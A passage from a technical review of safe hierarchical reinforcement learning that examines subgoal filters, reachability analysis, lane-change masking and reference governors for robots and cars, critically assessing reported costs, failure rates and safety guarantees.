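ITES was far more successful than the single-level methods, and its average cost was within the limit in every task. Some of the other methods had lower costs, but often because they did nothing. CUP, for example, averaged a cost of 6.8 in the C-shaped maze but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stayed where it was, like the worker in the 3×3 grid that never moves.

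A robot can keep its average cost within the limit and still enter the danger zone. An average cost of 183 in the W-shaped maze means that the robot spent more than a third of a full-length episode too close to a wall, and the limit of 200 would allow 40%. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst episode was. A robot that avoids the danger zone in nine episodes and spends 250 steps there in the tenth has an average cost of 25, which meets the limit for the C-shaped maze.

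The paper's results for the C-shaped maze cast doubt on its claim that ITES consistently meets the budget across seeds. If every result lay between 0 and the budget of 25, with a mean of 15.2, the standard deviation could be at most $\sqrt{15.2 \times 9.8}$, or about 12. The usual correction for a sample of five raises this maximum to about 14. The reported spread is 17.3. If this is a standard deviation, as in the paper's graphs, at least one of the averaged results must have exceeded the budget.

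The cost limit also affects which method looks best. In CarGoal1, an easier task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, ITES earned a reward of 18.3 with a cost of 21.7, against a limit of 40. SafeDreamer, a single-level method that also uses a world model, earned 6.6 with a cost of 0. The paper describes SafeDreamer's caution as suboptimal because any policy with a cost of at most 40 counts as safe. This is reasonable if each violation causes a little wear, but not if a single violation could injure someone.

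ITES never entered the danger zone in CarRun, where a car has to drive straight without crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. The comparison method, Safe HIRO, adds a layer that replaces the worker's unsafe actions. It did better on the benchmark's cost score, which also reflects speed and distance to the walls, but earned a reward of 216, compared with 750 for ITES. Safe HIRO also needs a cost function that changes smoothly, so it could not be trained when the cost was either 0 or 1.

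### Safety at one level only

The maze experiment in which the robot broke the rule on its way to safe subgoals was part of a test of whether safety at one level is enough. Gorbov and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze, one with safety terms only for the manager and one with them only for the worker. Adding worker safety to the manager-only version lowered the safety cost further and made it less variable. This is direct evidence that choosing safe subgoals helps but is not enough, although the full version also had violations.

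The manager also helps the worker's safety check. In PointGoal1, another easy navigation task, the researchers removed the manager and trained a single policy with the same kind of imagined steps. Its safety cost was much higher than that of ITES. The imagined steps reached only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods, while the goal could be 100 to 200 steps away. With a manager, each subgoal is ten steps ahead, so the imagined steps cover nearly the whole path to it.

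*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) presents SPEIS, a method that puts the safety terms entirely in the acting policy, which has its own cost critic and Lagrange multiplier. SPEIS uses subgoals only during training. A subgoal policy suggests a point roughly midway to the final goal, measured in expected steps, and training pulls the acting policy towards what it would do if that point were its target.

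The suggested subgoals nevertheless moved away from obstacles, because the subgoal policy learned from the experience of a cautious robot. A simulated four-legged robot collided in 5.8% of trials with SPEIS, compared with 20% with a version without safety terms. For a simulated car, the rates were 5.1% and 23.9%. In successful trials, the car still spent an average of 20.7 steps within 0.3 metres of an obstacle. The training limit was 3.0, but it applied to a discounted sum, in which later steps count for less.

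### Filters for what the worker can achieve

Many other methods filter subgoals by whether the worker is skilled enough to reach them. HRAC, HERAKLES and S3 do this, but none of them checks whether the route is safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that HRAC's restriction of the manager to subgoals within $k$ steps does not reduce performance if the environment is deterministic and the worker is optimal. For any subgoal further away, there is a permitted one that makes the worker take the same $k$ actions. The restriction therefore does not by itself make the worker's route any safer. If the best route to a distant subgoal crosses a hazard in its first $k$ steps, some permitted subgoal sends the worker the same way.

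The restriction is also soft in practice. HRAC subtracts a penalty proportional to $\max(x/k - 1,\, 0)$ from the manager's objective, where $x$ is the distance to the subgoal in steps and $k$ is the distance beyond which the penalty applies. With $k=20$, the penalty for a subgoal 30 steps away is 0.5 times the penalty weight, and the manager may still issue that subgoal if the expected reward is high enough.

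*Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to stochastic environments, where the manager may choose any subgoal that some policy has a nonzero probability of reaching within $k$ steps. The restriction can now reduce performance, but only by a bounded amount that depends on how the states are connected. The theory assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover environments where the robot can have an accident from which it cannot recover.

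Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *HERAKLES*, describe a filter that does act at run time. The manager is a language model that picks from a menu of goals such as "collect wood", and a small neural network carries them out. Before each choice, an estimator predicts the probability $C(o,g)$ that the worker will achieve goal $g$ from the current observation $o$. Each goal then enters the menu with probability

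$$p_g = \max\big(C(o,g),\, \varepsilon\big),$$

provided that the worker has had enough practice at the goal and has succeeded at it sometimes. The floor $\varepsilon$, which is at most 0.1, gives the worker a chance to improve at goals that it usually fails. A filter meant for safety could not work this way. With the floor at 0.1, a goal with an estimated 2% chance of success would still appear on the menu one time in ten.

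Carta and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with five random seeds. It achieved the unfamiliar goal of collecting four pieces of wood 91% of the time, while a language model that chose every elementary action itself did so 7% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because the researchers removed the game's hostile creatures and the need to eat and drink. In addition, the estimator's training labels record only whether the worker achieved the goal, so a worker that was badly hurt while collecting wood would get the same label as one that was unharmed.

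*S3* favours subgoals with predictable results. A network predicts the distribution of the state in which the worker will be after $c$ steps, and the manager's reward includes a term that depends on

$$\Phi(s,g) = -\beta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t).$$

The trace of the covariance is the total variance of the state the worker is predicted to reach, so $\Phi$ is higher when the worker tends to end up in the same place. In Ant Fall, where a four-legged robot must push a block into a gap and cross it, the method succeeded in 37% of episodes, compared with 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC. It had no advantage in an ordinary maze, where walking is already predictable.

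Preferring predictable subgoals may sometimes also improve safety. In a related task, Ant Push, a block obstructs the path, and pushing it from the wrong side makes the goal permanently unreachable. Small differences in how the robot touches the block lead to very different results, so a preference for predictable subgoals steers the manager away from risky pushes. In an illustration from this task, many of the states where the worker ended up were in the hazardous area after one million training steps, but by five million they formed a tight cluster outside it.

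This works only where danger makes the result less predictable. A robot that always crosses the same danger zone and arrives at the same spot has zero variance. The reward term is also potential-based shaping, which is intended to leave the optimal policy unchanged. It can help the manager learn faster, but if the optimal policy goes through a hazard, adding the term won't change that.

A worker that takes the shortest path from 4 to 6 in the 3×3 grid would meet the criteria of all three methods. The subgoal is two steps away, and the worker always reaches it and lands in the same state, but every trip goes through the unsafe centre. The results from the C-shaped maze are consistent with this. HRAC, a version of HRAC with a Lagrange multiplier for the manager, and ITES all succeeded at similar rates, between 89% and 93%, but ITES reduced the safety cost by 42%. The success rate was therefore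 a poor measure of how much time the robot spent in danger.

### Grouping states by where the worker ends up

A more systematic approach divides the state space into regions and asks which regions the worker can reach from which others. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, present a method called GARA that learns such a division. Let $R_k(G,G')$ be the set of states in which the worker may be after $k$ steps if it starts anywhere in region $G$ and aims for region $G'$. GARA looks for regions that satisfy

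$$R_k(G,G') \subseteq G' \quad\text{or}\quad R_k(G,G') \cap G' = \emptyset,$$

so that the worker reaches the target either from everywhere in $G$ or from nowhere in it. If it succeeds from only part of the region, GARA splits the region in two and checks each half again.

To check a whole region at once, GARA trains a network to predict the worker's state after $k$ steps and passes it to Ai2, a verification tool that calculates a set containing every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. In a U-shaped maze, averaged over 20 runs, GARA came close to the success rate of a method with hand-made regions, while HIRO did not learn the task in the same time. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) adds a middle level that chooses nearer subgoals on the way to a distant region. This version, STAR, also splits a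 region only after the network's prediction error has stayed low for some time, because a split based on a worker that is still changing would soon be out of date.

This calculation covers every starting state in a region, so it is much closer to the all-runs test than a single success rate is. But it considers only the state after step $k$, so a worker that crosses a hazard at step 3 and still arrives on time satisfies the condition. Ai2's guarantee also applies only to the prediction network, not to the robot. If the network's predictions are wrong, the calculated set may leave out states that the worker can reach.

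## Computing where the worker can go before approving a subgoal

GARA calculates where the worker will be after $k$ steps and ignores the states in between. Forward reachability closes this gap by following the worker through the trip. The filter fixes a candidate subgoal, runs the worker's policy through a model of the robot's motion, and calculates the set $R_t$ of states that the robot may occupy at each time $t$. Let $O_t$ contain the states in which the robot would touch an obstacle at that time. The filter approves the subgoal if

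$$R_t \cap O_t = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t \in [0, H],$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the length of time that the calculation covers.

In the 3×3 grid, the shortest-path worker commanded from 4 to 6 has $R_1 = \{5\}$, so the filter rejects the command. The filter also rejects the command for the worker that detours nine times in ten, because $R_1 = \{1, 5\}$. It approves the command for the worker that always detours, because the sets are $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{6\}$. If every $R_t$ contains all the states that the robot could really be in, the filter is an all-runs test that stops at time $H$.

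### How RusTReach chooses a subgoal

Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, built such a filter for a simulated quadcopter and a simulated car. A route planner first supplies a series of waypoints, and the straight line from each waypoint to the next misses every obstacle at the start of the run. The worker is a neural network that learned to reach nearby points in an empty space, so it has no training in avoiding anything. It may also swing wide of the line because of its momentum. The filter, RusTReach, therefore chooses subgoals along the line instead of always commanding the next waypoint. Every 0.1 seconds it goes through these steps:

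1. It finds the point on the line closest to the vehicle and marks out a stretch of up to 5 metres in each direction, cut off at the waypoints.
2. It spaces five candidate subgoals evenly along this stretch and puts the one closest to the next waypoint first.
3. It divides the 100 milliseconds available for the decision equally, so each candidate gets 20.
4. It calculates where the vehicle could go in the next second if the worker aimed for the first candidate. If this region misses every obstacle throughout, RusTReach issues the candidate and ignores the rest.
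5. If the candidate fails, RusTReach tries the next. If all five fail, it declares the state "irrecoverable", and some outside system has to take over.

RusTReach represents the region in step 4 as a series of boxes. Each box gives a range for each of the quadcopter's twelve state variables, which include its position, tilt and speed. The first box has zero width because it contains only the current state. RusTReach gives the centre of the box to the worker's policy, which returns an action. It then works out how fast each face of the box could move outwards under that action, and moves the faces accordingly to get the next box. It repeats this until the boxes cover the full second.

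RusTReach first runs the calculation with time steps of 0.1 seconds. If it estimates that it has time for another run, it halves the step and repeats the calculation. Shorter steps give tighter boxes, which are less likely to touch an obstacle and make the filter reject a good subgoal. RusTReach is an "anytime" algorithm, meaning that it always has an answer ready when its time runs out.

The worker carries out only the first tenth of the approved second before RusTReach chooses again. This lets the filter correct its mistakes early, but the manager now makes a decision at every control step. The filter therefore no longer has fewer checks to make, which is one of the usual advantages of filtering commands instead of actions.

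### What the quadcopter experiment measured

Potteiger and colleagues tested the method on a 100-by-100-metre map of a neighbourhood that the worker had not seen in training. They ran each method on the same 1,000 pairs of start and goal positions, once with fixed obstacles and once with obstacles that crossed the path at 0.5 metres per second. Two methods have no filter and always command the next waypoint. One uses the planner A\*, which may place waypoints far apart, and the other uses RRT with waypoints 3 metres apart. MFNLC is an earlier filter that bounds the worker's path differently. The "fixed action" version of RusTReach assumes the worker will repeat its current action for the whole second.

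| Method | Failures per 1,000, fixed obstacles | Mean time to goal | Failures per 1,000, moving obstacles | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only (A\*) | 338 | 13.5 s | 570 | 12.9 s |
| Waypoints only (RRT) | 133 | 33.7 s | 155 | 33.7 s |
| MFNLC | 4 | 30.5 s | 163 | 40.2 s |
| RusTReach, fixed action | 1 | 18.0 s | 149 | 18.9 s |
| RusTReach | 0 | 18.0 s | 66 | 19.7 s |

RusTReach had the fewest failures in both tests and was at least 1.7 times as fast as MFNLC. It took about 10 milliseconds on average to choose a subgoal on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

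A run counts as a failure if it ends in a collision, if it takes more than 100 seconds, or if the filter finds no safe subgoal, and the paper reports only the total. The 66 failures with moving obstacles could all be collisions or all be runs in which the filter rejected every candidate. Potteiger and colleagues attribute many of MFNLC's failures to timeouts and to hovering back and forth near obstacles, so the difference between 163 and 66 failures may come more from cautious behavior than from collisions.

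The results with fixed obstacles are too close to show which filter is better. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and a difference between zero and four failures could be due to chance. The mean times include only successful runs, so methods that fail on long trips look faster than they are. This probably explains why the A\* method appears slightly faster with moving obstacles than with fixed ones.

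A second experiment, in which the quadcopter had to fly through a narrow gap, shows how much the model of the worker matters. With fixed obstacles, 26% of runs failed without a filter, 54% failed with the fixed-action version of RusTReach, and 12% failed with the version that consulted the worker's policy along the way. The fixed-action version often rejected every subgoal, because a quadcopter turning towards the gap would hit the side if it repeated its current action for two seconds, the horizon in this test. With moving obstacles, 99% of runs failed with the fixed-action version and 18% with the version that consulted the policy.

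Because of these false alarms, the label "irrecoverable" may also be wrong. All five candidates lie on one straight line, so even if they all fail, the quadcopter might still be able to avoid a collision by moving to one side.

### Bounding the worker's path for all time

MFNLC stands for *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022). It uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step that the worker takes:

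$$V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t).$$

If $V$ is 3 in the current state, it cannot rise above 3 while the worker pursues this subgoal, so the robot stays in states where $V$ is at most 3, however long the trip takes. MFNLC draws a circle around the subgoal, meant to contain all of these states, and checks that the circle does not overlap any hazard. Drawing the circle is fast because a precomputed table gives the radius for each value of $V$.

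The circle has to contain the robot, so its radius is at least the distance from the robot to the subgoal. It extends just as far beyond the subgoal and to both sides. The gap in the narrow-gap experiment was about 0.9 metres wide, so MFNLC could not approve a subgoal in the middle of it until the quadcopter was within about 0.45 metres of the subgoal, even if the quadcopter was flying straight towards it. The method failed in 82% of those runs, many of which ended in a timeout or a slow drift into an obstacle.

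The guarantee that the robot stays safe forever also depends on $V$ falling at every step. Xiong and colleagues trained a neural network to represent $V$ and tested it on 100,000 sampled steps for each of four simulated robots. The conditions held on 97.1% to 99.7% of the steps, depending on the robot. The lowest figure was for a car that took an average of 417 steps to reach its goal on the easiest map, so about a dozen steps in a typical run would break the conditions. Many of these violations may be harmless, but the proof that the robot can never leave the circle requires the conditions to hold at every step. The circle's radius is also uncertain, because it comes from a numerical search for the furthest state, which can underestimate the maximum distance.

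The filter still helped in practice. On the hardest map, which had 128 hazardous zones, a four-legged robot using MFNLC entered a hazard in 8% of runs and reached the goal in the other 92%. A worker trained with penalties for entering hazards, and given waypoints by the same type of planner, entered a hazard in 44% of runs and reached the goal in 10%.

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) uses the same kind of region to decide when to change a command. Each subgoal on the route has its own region, which overlaps with the next one. If the robot leaves its current region without entering the next, the filter commands it to return to the previous subgoal. The worker can thus act as the fallback, without a separate safe controller. But by then the robot is outside the region that the filter checked, and the larger region that contains it may include an obstacle.

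### What the boxes can miss

RusTReach's boxes have a different weakness, because the worker's action is computed from a single point in each box. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post, and $x$ is its sideways position in metres, with the post at $x = 0$. The worker steers at 1 metre per second, to the right if $x \ge 0$ and to the left otherwise. The current box runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Its centre is 0.1, so the calculation assumes that the robot will steer right, and the box for one second later runs from 0.9 to 1.3. But if the robot is at −0.05, it will steer left and end up at −1.05. If there is a ditch on that side, the filter will approve a command that takes the robot into it.

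A sound over-approximation has to allow for every action the worker might choose anywhere in the box. Here the sideways speed could be anything from −1 to 1, which gives a box from −1.1 to 1.3. This box contains every possible run, but it also contains the post, which no run touches, so the filter would reject the command even if there were no ditch. The filter could avoid such false alarms by splitting the box at zero and following the two halves separately, but this takes more computation.

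The worker in RusTReach is unlikely to change direction so abruptly, and Potteiger and colleagues observed that the centre gave a reasonably good estimate. In a two-second example with the car, the boxes followed the true path throughout, while the fixed-action boxes soon diverged from it. This is evidence about typical runs, but an all-runs test must also cover the exceptions. A sound version would also need a starting box wide enough to cover sensor errors, and extra room at each step for wind and faults in the vehicle model.

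Tools that do this already exist. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four programs that calculate sets enclosing the possible behaviour of systems controlled by neural networks. In one of the twelve test problems, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The tool must show that, from a range of starting positions and speeds, the car will keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. One of the programs, CORA, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it still has to calculate the sets, because successful simulations can't prove that every run is safe.

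With twelve state variables, the quadcopter would be among the harder problems for such tools. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a newer program, CLIPPER, and compares it with CORA on the 2025 version of the test problems. Of the largest problems, CLIPPER solved two that CORA did not, one of them involving an aeroplane that also has twelve state variables. The comparison used discrete time steps, so it did not cover what happens between them. An engineer can wait for such an analysis while designing a system, but RusTReach has only 20 milliseconds per candidate. Potteiger and colleagues judged the more precise methods too slow, even with parallel computing, and chose the centre-point estimate for its speed.

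Workers that act partly at random are even harder to check. *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026), which plans sequences of learned skills for a robot arm, treats forward simulation as an intractable way to check a partly random skill. For each skill, it instead learns a map of where collisions are likely, and the planner checks this map before choosing the skill. This is closer to testing how likely a collision is than to testing whether every possible run avoids one.

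### What happens after the horizon

Even a perfect set of boxes would cover only one second. In the narrow-gap experiment, the quadcopter took about four seconds to travel about four metres, so a subgoal five metres away would take several seconds to reach. RusTReach therefore checks only the beginning of the trip before approving such a subgoal, and relies on later checks for the rest.

Later checks may come too late to prevent a collision. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away, a check that looks only one second ahead would let it continue, because it covers only 10 metres in that time. But if its brakes can slow it at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it is already certain to hit the wall unless it can steer round it. In the earlier proof's terms, the filter has approved a command that returns control to the manager outside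 $K$, the set of states from which the manager will always have another safe command.

One remedy is to make every approved plan long enough to include a complete stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) plans eight time steps ahead for a robot that needs six to stop. The method estimates the reachable sets from 500 steps of recorded motion, so it doesn't need an existing model of the robot.

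A filter can also require each plan to end in a viability kernel, a set of states from which the worker can remain safe indefinitely, as in model predictive control. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate this set from what the robot observes. Using the estimates reduced collisions, especially when the planning horizon was short. But the network can classify a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable, so the method does not guarantee that a safe plan will exist at the next step. Reference governors avoid this error by testing a command against the worker's entire future response. Other methods calculate backwards from the target and the obstacles.

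### Masking lane changes in traffic

A filter also has to predict where the obstacles will be. RusTReach receives the obstacles' motion as an input, and in its experiments the obstacles moved in straight lines at a constant speed. Drivers are less predictable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) filters a car's high-level options. It assumes that other vehicles will keep their current speed or take their most likely action, so an approved option can become dangerous if a driver does something less likely.

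Set-based prediction instead calculates every place that another vehicle could occupy. A vehicle that can move at up to 0.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within half a metre of its present position after one second. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) narrows these sets by assuming that road users obey certain traffic rules, and also accounts for vehicles that may be hidden from view.

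Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, used this kind of prediction to filter a manager's choices on a motorway. The manager can tell the car to change to the left or right lane or to carry on. For each choice, a conventional planner generates paths lasting up to 2.7 seconds and adds emergency braking to the end of each. The filter permits the choice if at least one path, including the braking, avoids everywhere the other vehicles could reach. If no choice passes, a cruise controller with its own proof of safety takes over.

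The safe-path test fails when the worker is free to choose a different route. This similar check avoids that problem because the worker is the planner, and the car is meant to follow the path that the filter checked. The check's horizon also covers the whole lane change, which is necessary because the manoeuvre takes about two seconds and the manager cannot cancel it.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the filter on recorded German motorway traffic, using two types of neural network as the manager. Without the filter, the managers caused collisions in 1.3% and 0.8% of test runs and reached their goals in 95% and 97%. With it, they caused no collisions but reached their goals in only 88% and 75%. The figures exclude collisions the car did not cause, because the recorded vehicles could not react to it.

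Managers trained with the filter came to depend on it. Without it, they collided in 23% and 27% of runs, far more often than managers that had never had a filter. The filter had kept them out of the dangerous situations in which they could have learned to avoid collisions. Managers that trained without the filter and received it only for the test had no collisions and reached their goals 87% of the time. A designer who trains in simulation can therefore add the filter after training, although training with it took fewer steps.

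City traffic made the filter much more restrictive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extended the method to intersections. Each approved plan covers 0.4 seconds of normal driving followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes to a standstill immediately or clears the intersection first. If the next check finds no safe choice, the car carries out the fail-safe part of its last approved plan, even if this means abandoning a lane change. The car caused no collisions at the three intersections tested, but it reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of runs. Without the safety checks, it reached the goal in 44% to 75% of runs and caused collisions in 1.4% to 7.2%.

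These results depend on the choice of test cases. The researchers left out pedestrians and cyclists, and any case that began in a state from which the car could not guarantee its safety. The second exclusion matches the earlier proof's assumption that the system starts inside $K$. A car on a real street would also have to start inside $K$ for the filter's guarantee to apply.

In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a more recent system, the manager is a language model that ranks manoeuvres such as "decelerate and stay in lane". For each one, the filter calculates the states that the car could reach while performing the manoeuvre and avoiding other vehicles. It approves the first manoeuvre for which this set stays non-empty throughout the horizon. In one example, the model's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right-hand lane. The set was non-empty at 2.3 seconds but empty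 at 2.4, because the vehicle in front blocked every remaining path, so a filter with a two-second horizon would have approved the manoeuvre.

Lin and colleagues cannot calculate this set exactly, so they use an over-approximation. Over-approximating the car's own safe options makes the filter less cautious, whereas over-approximating the places that other vehicles might occupy makes it more cautious. An empty set proves that the car has no safe path, but a non-empty set may contain only states that a real car could not reach, because the calculation treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within fixed limits. Approval therefore doesn't prove that a safe path exists or that the car will take it. To keep the car safe in such cases, the system also calculates a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

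## How reference governors test a command against the worker's whole response

Reference governors, command filters that control engineers have developed since the 1990s, predict the worker's response for all future time, whereas a filter that looks one or two seconds ahead relies on its next check to catch later problems. A governor sits in front of an existing controller, such as an autopilot that flies a drone to a chosen position and holds it there. The controller and the machine together act as the worker, and the target value, or reference, is the command. The governor passes on a requested command if the worker can follow it without breaking a limit. Otherwise, it issues a command part of the way towards the request.

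Governors need a stable worker, one that settles under a constant command into a resting state that depends only on that command. A drone that circles its target forever does not meet this requirement. The requirement makes such a long prediction possible, but it is also the main obstacle to using governors with learned workers.

### Testing the state and the command together

Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh (2025), in *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems*, describe the standard design for a linear system. At time step $t$ the worker has state $x(t)$ and command $v(t)$, and the limits apply to its outputs $y(t)$, such as a position or a pressure:

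$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + Dv(t).$$

The four matrices describe the machine with its controller switched on. If the worker starts in state $x$ and the command stays at $v$, the output after $j$ steps is

$$y(j) = CA^{j}x + \big[\,C(I-A^{j})(I-A)^{-1}B + D\,\big]\,v.$$

In a stable system, $A^j$ shrinks towards zero. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, and the output approaches a final value that depends only on $v$. The maximal output admissible set contains every pair of state and command for which the output stays within its limits $Y$ the whole time:

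$$O_\infty = \{\,(x,v) : y(j) \in Y \text{ for all } j = 0, 1, 2, \dots \}.$$

The governor approves command $v$ in state $x$ only if the pair $(x,v)$ belongs to this set. This is an all-runs test with no time limit, but the model above is deterministic, so there is only one run to check.

Testing the command alone would only check where the worker ends up. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) calls a command steady-state admissible if the worker's eventual resting state satisfies the limits. A reference governor requires this too, but it also checks the response leading up to that state, because the worker can break a limit before it comes to rest. Freiheit, Anand and Ossareh (2020), in *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems*, give the example of a robot that swings past its target position and hits something.

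Suppose a worker's position must stay at or below 1.0. The worker behaves like a mass on a damped spring and overshoots each change of command by 20% before it settles. If it starts at rest at position $p$ and receives a higher command $v$, its peak position is

$$p + 1.2\,(v - p).$$

The manager requests 0.9 while the worker is at rest at 0. The target is within the limit of 1.0, but the worker would peak at 1.08, so the governor blocks the command. The largest command it can issue from rest is $1/1.2$, or about 0.833, which gives a peak of exactly 1.0. Once the worker has settled at 0.833, the governor can issue 0.9, because the peak is now only 0.913.

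The worker's position is not enough to settle the matter either, because its speed also counts:

| Worker's state | Command | Highest position from then on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest at 0 | 0.9 | 1.08 | refuse |
| At rest at 0 | 0.833 | 1.0 | approve |
| At 0.9, rising towards the 1.0 peak | 0.9 | above 1.0 | refuse |
| At rest at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | approve |
| At rest at 0.833 | 0.9 | 0.913 | approve |

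In the third case, the worker is on course for exactly 1.0, and raising the command from 0.833 to 0.9 would push it past 1.0. In the fourth, the worker has the same position and command but no momentum.

### Why the last command is a safe fallback

When the governor cannot approve the manager's request $r(t)$, it moves the command as far towards the request as the set allows:

$$v(t) = v(t-1) + \kappa\,\big(r(t) - v(t-1)\big), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

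At each step the governor chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which $(x(t), v(t))$ is in $O_\infty$. With $\kappa = 1$ the worker receives the full request, and with $\kappa = 0$ it keeps the previous command. In the example, the previous command is 0 and the request is 0.9, so the governor first chooses $\kappa = 0.833/0.9$, or about 0.93. After that, $\kappa$ is 0 while the worker rises towards its peak and 1 once the worker has settled.

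Keeping the previous command is always safe if the model is right. When the governor approved that command, it checked every later output on the assumption that the command would not change. One step later, the remaining outputs are the same, minus the first. The new state and the old command therefore form a pair in $O_\infty$, and $\kappa = 0$ passes the test. By induction, the governor never runs out of safe commands if it starts with one. The set $K$ also ensured that the manager always had a safe command, but here one is already known, because it is the previous command.

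Retreating does not have this property. If the worker is at rest at 0.833 and the manager commands it to return to 0, it will overshoot to −0.167, which is unsafe if there is a wall at −0.1. HiSaRL's fallback of returning to the previous subgoal is likewise a new command, so it needs its own check.

The argument also holds when the manager makes decisions at irregular intervals. Each approval covers an unchanged command for all time, so the manager can wait any number of steps before choosing again. It can also choose again at any moment, because the worker can always continue safely towards its current target. Interrupting the bridge-crossing option, by contrast, could leave the manager with no safe choice.

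### A finite list of checks for an endless future

The definition of $O_\infty$ contains a condition for every future step, and no computer can check infinitely many. Gilbert and Tan showed in 1991 how to replace them with a finite list. Their result, as Ayubirad and colleagues and other later papers state it, uses these conditions:

- The worker is stable, which for a linear system means that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1.
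- The pair $(C,A)$ is observable, so no part of the worker's motion stays hidden from the outputs forever.
- The limits on the outputs are bounded in every direction and leave some room around the resting state at zero.
- The final output must lie inside the limits by a small margin $\varepsilon$.

The last condition is the only one that changes which commands the governor allows. At a command of exactly 1.0, any oscillation above the command would exceed the limit. The oscillation in the spring model never dies out completely, so the governor would have to check every future peak. If it allows commands only up to 0.99, it can stop checking once the oscillation is sure to stay below 0.01. For a worker starting from rest at 0, the second peak is only 0.8% above the command. Observability and bounded limits ensure that only a bounded range of states can pass the test, so one stopping time is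 late enough for all of them.

Ossareh (2018), in *Reference Governors and Maximal Output Admissible Sets for Linear Periodic Systems*, uses eigenvalues to explain why a margin $\varepsilon$ is needed. Holding the command constant adds a part that never changes to the system. This part has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the combined system is not fully stable even when the worker is. The number of inequalities grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but a large $\varepsilon$ rules out useful commands.

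To build the list, Freiheit and colleagues start with the condition on the final output and add the conditions for step 0, step 1 and so on. For each new inequality, a linear program finds the largest value its left-hand side can take while all the earlier inequalities hold. If this value is within the limit, the new inequality is redundant. The list is complete at the first step that adds only redundant inequalities. It is built before the worker runs, so during operation the governor only has to use it to find $\kappa$.

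Ayubirad and colleagues needed 190 inequalities for an electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The command is the electrical power, and the hydrogen pressure must stay between 2.5 and 4.5 bar. In simulation, sudden changes between 3 and 14 kilowatts pushed the pressure outside this range. With the governor, the pressure stayed inside it, and the device produced more hydrogen than with a low-pass filter that slows every change in power enough to make the largest one safe. The result is encouraging, but the proof of safety does not strictly cover it, because the governor's model was a linear approximation around 7 kilowatts and the simulated electrolyser was nonlinear.

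### Disturbances and models built from data

A gust of wind or an error in the model can push the worker off its predicted path. A robust governor surrounds the prediction with a tube that contains every path the worker might take, and approves a command only if the whole tube stays within the limits. A wider tube leaves fewer admissible pairs of state and command.

Nguyen (2026), in *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty*, constructs such a tube without knowing the worker's equations. The method starts with a record of past commands and outputs and a bound on the disturbances. It keeps every linear model that could have produced the record, and uses one of them for the central prediction. The radius of the tube, $\rho_j$, starts at zero and grows according to

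$$\rho_{j+1} = q\,\rho_j + \beta_j + \omega.$$

Here $q$ bounds how much of an existing error can remain after one step, $\beta_j$ is the largest disagreement between the central model and the others at that step, and $\omega$ accounts for the disturbance. If $q$ is less than 1, old errors fade and the radius levels off. For example, with $q = 0.8$ and $\beta_j + \omega = 0.01$ at every step, the radius approaches $0.01/(1-0.8) = 0.05$. A governor that subtracted this amount from the position limit of 1.0 would lower the first command in the overshoot example from 0.833 to about 0.79. If $q$ is 1 or more, the calculation gives no bound that holds for all time, and Nguyen notes that this can happen even when the real system is stable.

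Keeping the same command remains a safe fallback despite the extra uncertainty. Nguyen proves that when the governor repeats its prediction one step later with that command, the new tube lies entirely inside the old one. The proof covers the outputs only at the moments when the governor measures them, and it doesn't show that the worker will ever reach the requested target.

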